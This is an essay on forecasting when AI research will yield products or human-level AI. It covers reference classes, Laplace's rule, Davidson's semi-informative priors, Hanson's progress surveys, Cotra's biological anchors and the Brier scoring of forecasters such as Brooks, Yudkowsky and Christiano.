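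A rise in the share reflects a real change, but that could be shorter delays or a higher success rate. Suppose that successful lines now take between 1 and 15 years instead of 1 and 30, and that 10% still succeed. Each group of 300 then yields two products a year. It would also yield two a year if the delays had stayed the same and the success rate had doubled to 20%. The results would be identical for the first 15 years, after which the first group would stop at 30 products and the second would continue to 60. This difference doesn't matter to a fund that needs a product within five years, but it does matter to anyone claiming that delays have halved.

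The compiler also has to use the same starting event for every case. If a company publishes its paper on the day it launches the product, the lag from paper to product is zero, however long the work took. Competing companies have good reason to delay publication, which would shorten the measured lag without getting any product out sooner. Asking engineers when they first had a working version would help, though they may not be free to answer.

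It would also help to record where the research took place and whether the organisation already had customers for the product. Suppose university research takes 15 years to reach a product and company research takes five. If companies' share of the research rises from a fifth to four fifths, the average lag falls from 13 years to seven, even though neither kind of research has become faster. The fall would be real for AI as a whole, but a university group deciding whether to start a project should still expect to wait 15 years.

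Someone compiling the record could make the five-year comparison now for research that began in 2010 or 2015. For research that began in 2022, at the start of the chatbot boom, the five years won't be up until the end of 2027.

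## Turning a historical rate into a probability

A five-year success rate for older research helps a forecaster only if the new project resembles the old ones in ways that affect success. Every project belongs to many reference classes, and the choice among them can change the estimated probability severalfold. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

### One proposal, three rates

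Suppose a laboratory claims in a published paper that it can train language models on a hundredth of the usual text. It has shown the method working on a small model, and many other researchers are pursuing the same goal. A funder wants to know the chance of a product within 20 years.

The proposal is a published promise, like the 101 medical papers, of which five (5%) led to a licensed treatment in about two decades. But it also has a working demonstration, which makes it more like the 19 of those technologies that had a favourable randomised trial. All five licensed treatments presumably came from those 19, which would make the rate 26%.

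The proposal also serves a goal that a whole field is pursuing. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, roughly estimates the chance of success for ambitious technologies of this kind at 25% within 100 years of effort (cautious) or 50% within 50 years (optimistic). These become about 6% and 29% for the first 20 years, using a formula explained below. But the field could reach its goal through somebody else's method. If ten rival methods had equal chances and only one could win, 29% for the field would mean about 3% for this laboratory.

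The laboratory belongs to all three groups. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with adequate statistics, according to *Computing Reference Classes* (2013). Here that might be companies trying to train models on less data, but there are few of them, and most are too young to have clearly succeeded or failed. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a class of extremely similar cases can be so small that it biases the forecast.

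Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difficulty is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is a real problem, because if a probability is only a model's prediction, two models can give different probabilities without contradiction. That may well be right, but a funder still has to choose which probability to act on.

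Sometimes the choice of rate doesn't affect the decision. If success would pay back 50 times the investment, the funder breaks even on average at a 2% chance, and every rate above is higher than that. If it would pay back only ten times, the funder needs a 10% chance, and the decision depends on how much weight the small demonstration deserves.

### Laplace's rule

Human-level AI is harder to forecast this way because nobody has built it. Most people date the field from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had been trying for 64 years without success. A plain success rate would be zero out of 64, and using it as a forecast would mean treating success as impossible.

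The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this while thinking about sunrises. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *N* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

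(*s* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession calculates the ordinary success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Statisticians call these additions "virtual" observations. They keep a forecaster from becoming certain after three successes in a row, and they matter less as real observations accumulate.

With 64 failures and no successes, the chance of human-level AI in the following year is 1/66. To get the chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036, we multiply the yearly chances of failure: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81. The chance of success is the remaining 16/81, or about 20%.

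The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly anyone should have believed those odds, though some of the people there were optimistic. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first decade rises to 99%.

### Davidson's estimate for human-level AI

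Tom Davidson wanted to keep Laplace's method but use a more sensible starting assumption. He was working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how much effort was going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet, but nothing about what AI could do. He asked what that person should believe at the end of 2020.

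His main change was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort, which Laplace's rule fixes at 1/2. The forecaster also chooses a number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly they hold their starting view. With a first-trial probability of 1/*X* and one virtual success, they begin as if they had already seen one success in *X* trials.

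Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/100 and one virtual success falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten virtual successes, they fall only to 1/110, because they were much surer of their starting estimate.

Davidson mostly used one virtual success. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(*X* + *n*). The yearly chances of failure cancel as before, and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

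*m* / (*X* + *n* − 1 + *m*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the formula gives 16/81 again. If *X* is 300, it gives 16/379, or about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

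The 64 failures greatly lower the estimate of the optimist in the top row but barely change that of the sceptic in the bottom row. A sceptic who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years has learned very little from the first 64. The long record of failure is therefore a good reply to someone who expected quick success, but it can't by itself justify a chance as low as 1%. Anyone that pessimistic must have had another reason, and should say what it is.

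To choose *X*, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
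| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class is based on a list of 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list has the survivorship bias described earlier, and Davidson lowered his cautious estimate to allow for it. The second class is used to check for implausible results. If applying the same reasoning to every ambitious project of 2020 implied that several would transform the world within ten years, the first-trial probability must be too high. The third class has perhaps two members. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

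Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He called the arguments for it "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. He also found that this input affected the result more than any other, and described it as "both important and highly uncertain". He deserves credit for saying so plainly, because readers can easily mistake a guess for a measurement when it appears in a formula.

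The 4% is based on the assumption that every year of research is worth the same. Davidson also tried counting a trial each time total AI research to date grew by 1%, which raised the central estimate to 8%. Counting a trial each time the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system grew by 1% raised it to about 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the 16 years.

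These versions need a forecast of how much developers will spend. Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his lower case and $100 billion in his higher one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than the lower figure.

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central figure for 2100 was 20%.

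If a forecast allows for the chance that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic starting estimate may not lead to a higher probability later. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it was possible, a 1/10 chance of success in the first year. By 2020, 64 years of failure should have raised their belief in impossibility to 67%, leaving a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who started at 1/100 would also end up at about 6%, because the failures would have surprised them much less and so raised their belief in impossibility by less.

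### Does research come in yearly trials?

Researchers build on earlier results, so a project's 30th year should usually have a better chance of success than its first. But Davidson's basic model gives the first year the highest chance and lowers it after each failure. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event and called the method "useless".

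Davidson accepted that the assumption is false and gave three replies. A forecaster who thinks success was impossible in the first decade can start counting in 1966. They can also split AGI into several tasks that researchers must all complete, which makes early success very unlikely. Finally, he argued that the inputs matter much more than the exact shape of the curve.

He tested the second reply by keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25% and varying the number of tasks. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because having more tasks makes success in the early years less likely, so the later years must account for more of the 25%.

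This is a good answer for the person in isolation, who doesn't know how many tasks are left and must allow for there being only one. It is much weaker for anyone who has been following the research. In Davidson's figures, applying Laplace's rule to each unfinished task separately gives a chance by 2036 of 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This assumes that success at one task doesn't help with the others, which is too pessimistic for AI, but the figures show that knowing what remains can matter far more than the number of years already spent.

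The same applies to a single line of research. A funder could use the formula if they know only that a laboratory has worked for six years without a product. But if they also know that the method works and that the laboratory lacks only a cheaper chip, it would be foolish to ignore that and just count years.

Davidson never meant the 8% as a final answer, and it is now mainly of historical interest. He noted that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%. The basic yearly estimate also falls. With *X* = 300 and 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance over the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. AI improved enormously in the last six of those years, but the formula counts every year without AGI as a failure, regardless of progress.

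### Hanson's survey of how far AI had come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate how much progress the field had made. After going back to an AI conference in 2012, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that research on reasoning with probabilities had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in the previous 20 years. Other researchers at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed, and most saw no acceleration.

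If 20 years of work covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI, the whole distance takes 400 years at that rate, or 200 years if the work covers 10%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

He kept asking people until 2017. He asked about each person's subfield as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, which was sensible because people tend to redefine a field around whatever worked. The answers varied widely. Claire Cardie said that language processing had come 20% of the way, and Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability before the 20 years began.

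AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level.

| Who answered | Median wait for human-level AI, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| About 15 experts whom Hanson asked, 2012–2017 | 372 years |
| 8 people in the 2016 survey with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 years |
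| All 107 people counted from the 2016 survey | 36 years |
| 69 people in the 2016 survey with less than 10 years in their subfield | 24 years |

The method's estimates range from 24 to 372 years depending on who answers, so it does not measure much. But the pattern makes sense if progress had recently sped up, because a newcomer's average would cover only the fast years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. Hanson's respondents also worked in a different mix of subfields, some of which hardly appear in the larger survey.

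The most damaging objection is that steady progress may have depended on growth in computing power. The computing available to AI researchers had grown perhaps a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson first asked. If steady progress needed growth like that, another 372 years of it would require about 10⁵⁶ times the starting level of computing power. Davidson cites an estimate that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so less than 10¹⁸ times as much computation would match evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone designing it. Engineers seem unlikely to need vastly more than that.

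The evidence on language models makes it difficult for a defender to argue that ideas were the real obstacle and extra computing contributed little, though people still disagree about exactly how much each contributed. A better argument is that computing can't grow a thousandfold every 20 years for ever, and if it slows down, progress may slow too. That is a reason to distrust the 36-year estimate as well as the 372-year one.

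Percentages are also a poor scale for progress that compounds. If a field has come 5% of the way to its goal in 20 years and its ability doubles every five years, it will reach the goal in about 22 more years. A straight-line projection would give another 380 years.

Some of the answers now look badly wrong. If progress continued at the rate implied by Cardie's 20% in 2013, with no acceleration, language processing would reach human level in the 2090s. In late 2026, language models already translate, summarise and answer specialist questions better than most people can, although they still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. On the same assumption, Melanie Mitchell's 5% for reasoning by analogy pointed to about 2390, but current models easily solve the sort of letter puzzles that her early program Copycat tackled.

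Other answers have held up better. In 2014 Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, and robots still fumble objects that a child can pick up. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt said that work on explanations people can understand had come less than 0.5% of the way, which fits the trouble interpretability researchers have had since.

Hanson's method did worst where progress sped up soon after people answered. There were a few hints of this at the time, such as Henry Kautz telling Hanson in 2016 that language research had accelerated noticeably over the previous five years. A straight line through 20 years of history gives those five years only a quarter of the weight, even though they were probably the best guide to the next ten.

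### What a panel expected in 2026

Another way to include what people know about AI is to ask them directly for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

The milestone was a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

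The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread the 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

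These dates may seem late to anyone who has watched AI write software or prove theorems in 2026. They are late partly because the milestone requires AI to beat the best professionals in every occupation. If it did so in only 95 occupations out of 100, the milestone would remain unmet, though the economy would already look very different. Panellists might also take some time to agree that a system had passed.

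The panel was much more confident than Davidson, who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100. His definition was stricter on cost and the range of tasks, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. The panellists had seen what AI could do, which he had deliberately left out of his estimate.

Their forecasts aren't base rates, though, and nobody can check the 2050 date for a long time. AI nearly reached one of their shorter-term forecasts while the survey was still open. When it opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success on a test run by the evaluation group METR. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

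### Moving the rate for a particular project

Most people forecast a project by thinking through the steps that remain. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. The members all expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He answered that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it.

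The remedy, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky first described in 1979, is to start from the record of similar projects and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets this out in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, records its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how predictable such projects are, and then moves the estimate towards the class average, by more when the projects are less predictable.

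Suppose similar research lines took an average of 12 years to reach a first sale, and a laboratory expects to need three. If past estimates of this kind had a correlation of 0.25 with the actual times, the forecaster should move a quarter of the way from 12 towards three, to just under ten years. If there was no correlation, the forecaster should ignore the laboratory's estimate and stay at 12.

We can update the chance of success with Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose an outside group now tries to reproduce the laboratory's result on a model 100 times larger. We guess that half of the research lines that eventually succeed would pass such a test at this stage, as would a tenth of those that eventually fail. A pass is therefore five times as likely for a line that will succeed as for one that will fail, so it would raise the odds to 5 to 19,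 a chance of about 21%. Failing the test would lower the chance to about 3%.

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears among successes than among failures. A confident founder and a clever explanation of why the method should work are common among failures, so they should hardly change the estimate. An independent replication on a larger model is rarer among failures and should change it more. In AI, how much to adjust the estimate is mostly guesswork, because nobody has recorded what failed lines of research looked like in their third year.

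In the comparison of cancer papers described earlier, five of the 11 successes had industry funding, as did six of the 59 failures. Funding was therefore about 4.5 times as common among the successes, though this ratio is rough because the numbers are small. A forecaster can use it without knowing whether the money caused the success, because industry funding is still informative if companies are just good at spotting projects that were going to work anyway.

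A funder can easily count the same evidence twice. They might start with the 26% rate for ideas with a working demonstration, then multiply the odds by five because the laboratory's demonstration is impressive. That gives 64%, but the demonstration was already the reason for choosing the 26% rate. Counting investors can lead to the same mistake. If ten of them fund a laboratory after seeing the same result, their decisions are mostly one piece of evidence, and a funder who has also seen the result has already used it.

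Sometimes the evidence about a project is good enough to make the base rate unimportant. Davidson's example is the next iPhone, since nobody needs a prior once Apple has announced the release date. He also thought his method was less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they could for many years with the number of transistors on a chip. If a laboratory halves the amount of text its models need every six months, on a test that outsiders run, that trend is better evidence than a base rate about whether it will reach its technical goal. To judge whether anyone will pay for the result, the funder still has to rely mostly on what happened to earlier research.

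## Scoring the people who made the forecasts

Funders usually ask someone who knows the field for a probability instead of working it out themselves, so they need to know how good that person's earlier forecasts were. The obvious measure is a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. By Marcus's own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct.

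A 94% hit rate is impressive only if the predictions could easily have failed. The first prediction on Marcus's new list is that nobody will reach AGI in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts many people would publicly disagree.

### Why hit rates favour people who forecast products

Suppose 5 of 100 speculative research lines will become products. A research forecaster gives a 50% chance to ten of them, including all five successes, and 0% to the rest. A product forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 100 launches that companies have already announced, and 90 of them happen.

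The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Each of the research forecaster's ten picks has a gap of 0.5 whether the line succeeds or fails, which adds 0.25 to the total. The other 90 add nothing, so the total is 2.5 and the average is 0.025. For the product forecaster, each launch that happens adds 0.01 and each that doesn't adds 0.81, for an average of 0.09.

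| Forecaster | Picks that came true | Brier score | Score for stating only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 50% | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| Products | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The research forecaster was wrong about half of the picks but had nearly 50% less error than someone who gave every item a 5% chance. The product forecaster knew that about 90% of announced launches happen but could not tell which ten would not.

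Brier scores from different subjects aren't comparable either. Someone who gives all 100 research lines a 0% chance scores 0.05, which beats the product forecaster and is only slightly worse than the base rate, despite missing every success. If one success would pay for many failures, a funder should also check how many of the successes a forecaster picked out. And with only five successes, the result can depend on a single line. If the research forecaster's ten picks had included three of the five, the score would have been 0.045, just better than the base rate; with two, it would have been 0.055, which is worse.

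The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that a project has a 30% chance of becoming a product can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.57 by claiming 90%.

### What the early AI researchers predicted

Most old AI forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Muehlhauser instead read histories of the field and tracked down the original statements for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy. The study examined the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly overhyped AI.

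Some early forecasts were as bold as their reputation. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 a machine would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

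Other forecasts became exaggerated as people repeated them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The same article described a robot, Shakey, as able to roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service. That only partly supports Muehlhauser's reading, because people can have a comparative advantage even in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs.

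The famous optimists weren't typical even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was clearly wrong by 1992. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022, and few people would say that computers had reached that level by then. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

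Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s centered on selling expert systems. If that is right, the "repeated" hype about human-level AI was mostly one episode, which is weak evidence for discounting every later forecast. The expert-systems boom is a better warning for people who forecast products.

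The published forecasts are also a poor sample of opinion. About 70% of those in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser couldn't say whether the critics of the time would have been convincing, but guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have been.

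### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Brooks has made it much easier to check his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

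Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. He says he also considered predicting when Bitcoin would fall to $200, since he thought it was absurdly expensive at about $13,000, but left this out because he knew nothing about the subject.

In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven more of his predictions, some of them 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marks all six as correct. They include electric cars reaching 30% of American sales (no earlier than 2027) and robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks (no earlier than 2028). The seventh was a "by" prediction, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026. It failed because one of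 the two companies in the business is still building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights to work on a moon landing.

This pattern supports a complaint from *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. One commenter pointed out that "no earlier than 2025" is still correct if the predicted event happens in 2060. It is also correct if the event never happens. Another replied that Brooks was answering car executives who in 2017 were promising self-driving cars within a few years.

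The reply is good, and probabilities would have settled the question. Suppose that in 2018 Brooks had given a 95% chance that driverless taxis would serve fewer than 50 big American cities at the end of 2027, and an executive had given 40%. If Brooks turns out to be right, he would score 0.0025 and the executive 0.36. If the executive had also said 95%, Brooks would deserve no special credit.

His definitions have caused more trouble. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major American city no earlier than 2032. Waymo appears to run one now. Brooks puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's staff can step in remotely, so the cars don't do what companies promised in 2018. But he counted services with remote help when he scored the prediction about 50 cities, which was generous because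 it made that prediction easier to refute. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, it would already have failed.

In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, another Hacker News thread, started by calvinfo, one commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering". Brooks had refused to count small four-legged robots as able to get around a home, partly because they are unsafe near children, but the original prediction did not include that condition. Others defended him on Waymo, arguing that companies' published figures on human intervention leave out remote help.

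He also takes credit for predicting that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, although he says he had no idea it would be language models. The critics are right about this one, because he originally predicted the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning.

Even so, people can make these objections only because Brooks published his wording and kept it unchanged for eight years. Few AI forecasters have given their critics as much to examine, though his scorecard lacks an independent judge.

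### Finding the wrong input in Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast called "biological anchors", which put the most likely time for human-level AI around the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the human brain and all of animal evolution. Cotra then estimated how soon AI developers would reach that level, allowing for better algorithms that need less computing.

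Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment, draws on a report card by John Crox. Crox compared Cotra's assumed growth rates, and Davidson's later ones, with Epoch AI's figures, which use data from 2020 to 2025. The 2.8 in the table follows from the two numbers below it.

| What grows each year | Assumed growth | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
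| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| The two combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Growth in effective computing mattered much more than the strange comparisons with evolution, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose developers needed a trillion times more effective computing than they had in 2020. Reaching that would take about 22 years if effective computing grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. If the target were ten times too high, the error would add less than two years in either case.

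Cotra had based the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test faster than they can improve a general ability. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

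Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least research, so readers knew where to look for errors. The model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs, which made the result look more certain than it was.

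Cotra published every input, so Crox could replace the bad ones and keep the rest. Nobody could do the same with Hanson's estimate of a century or more, because it rested on experts' impressions of how far their fields had come.

But nobody has built human-level AI yet, so this isn't a score. *Astral Codex Ten* judges the corrected date by how well it matches current opinion, which it puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied even odds only in the late 2050s, though for a demanding milestone. Researchers also disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. There is fairly strong evidence that Cotra's input was too low, but much weaker evidence that 2030 is right. A critic who knows which date is fashionable will more easily notice errors that lead away from it than errors that lead toward it.

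### Can anyone claim credit without a scored record?

In May 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, objected to how its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, talked about forecasting. Yudkowsky had mocked people on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, for suddenly predicting that a weak form of AGI would arrive several years sooner than they had previously forecast. He implied that he had expected this, but he had no forecasts on the site himself.

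In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared people who boast of forecasting records they don't have to a financial pundit who always warns of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, someone must record predictions in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

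Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move earlier again, and a month later it did. Another user, Eli Tyre, answered that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. A third user said the Metaculus date jumps around so much that a five-year shift within three years was likely anyway. The site's date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September.

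Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than Hanson in an old debate about how AI would develop. Readers who went back to the debate found evidence for both. Hanson had expected AI to be able to use Cyc's hand-entered knowledge long before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models have refuted that. But Paul Christiano, who had helped develop learning from human preferences, thought that Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny team overtaking the world looked even less likely than it had at the time, because AI projects now cost billions. Both men had made so many claims that a supporter of either could list successes.

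Some replies defended unscored judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, said Yudkowsky had claimed to be right about AI, not to have a good record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Rob Bensinger argued that someone can reasonably think Metaculus is wrong on one question without being good at forecasting in general, and that readers can learn a little from an informal prediction. Another user thought scoring was useless for predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to calculate the score.

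Donald Hobson raised a harder problem. Someone who said in 1970 that future progress would come in computers and not in rockets would have been right about something important, but that prediction is hard to turn into one precise question. Jotto999 suggested asking several questions instead, such as how many people would own a computer compared with how many would have flown in a rocket, and how far the cost of each technology would fall. This seems to be the best answer to Hobson, although it takes more work than most people will do for a passing remark.

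Jotto999 has the stronger case about reputation. An informal prediction can be a reason to look into an argument, but it shouldn't make anyone trust the speaker over people who publish probabilities. The same standard applies to Yudkowsky's critics. Ben Garfinkel collected old statements to argue that Yudkowsky's record was poor, but he conceded in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that how he had found these examples affected their strength as evidence.

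Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to record one disagreement. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* specifies which problem counts as the hardest, which is usually the sixth, but the third if the sixth is about geometry. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold standard in July 2025.

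Yudkowsky won, with a Brier score of about 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85. Both scores are bad because the event happened and both men had thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this kind of question. Christiano had warned that a single bet would be mostly noise.

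### Problems that a score doesn't solve

Many predictions can never be scored. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a popular critic of AI, who said in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year, and the other two companies also grew. But most of Zitron's later predictions were either impossible to test or not yet due. Anyone who compiles a record should report how many predictions they left out as vague, because a forecaster can keep a good score by being clear only about easy questions.

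A prediction can also be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Luu notes that futurists often count a prediction as correct even if it took two to twenty times longer than predicted to come true. By Luu's count, the futurist Ray Kurzweil got 7% of a set of predictions right, while Kurzweil's admirers cite 86%.

Asking for probabilities at more than one date gives such forecasters the partial credit they deserve. Suppose an optimist gives a research line an 80% chance of a product within 10 years and 95% within 20, and a sceptic gives it 5% and 10%. The product arrives in year 15. The optimist scores 0.64 at ten years and 0.0025 at twenty (lower is better), while the sceptic scores 0.0025 and 0.81. The optimist does better on average, but the sceptic's forecast would have been more useful to a fund that had to return its investors' money after ten years.

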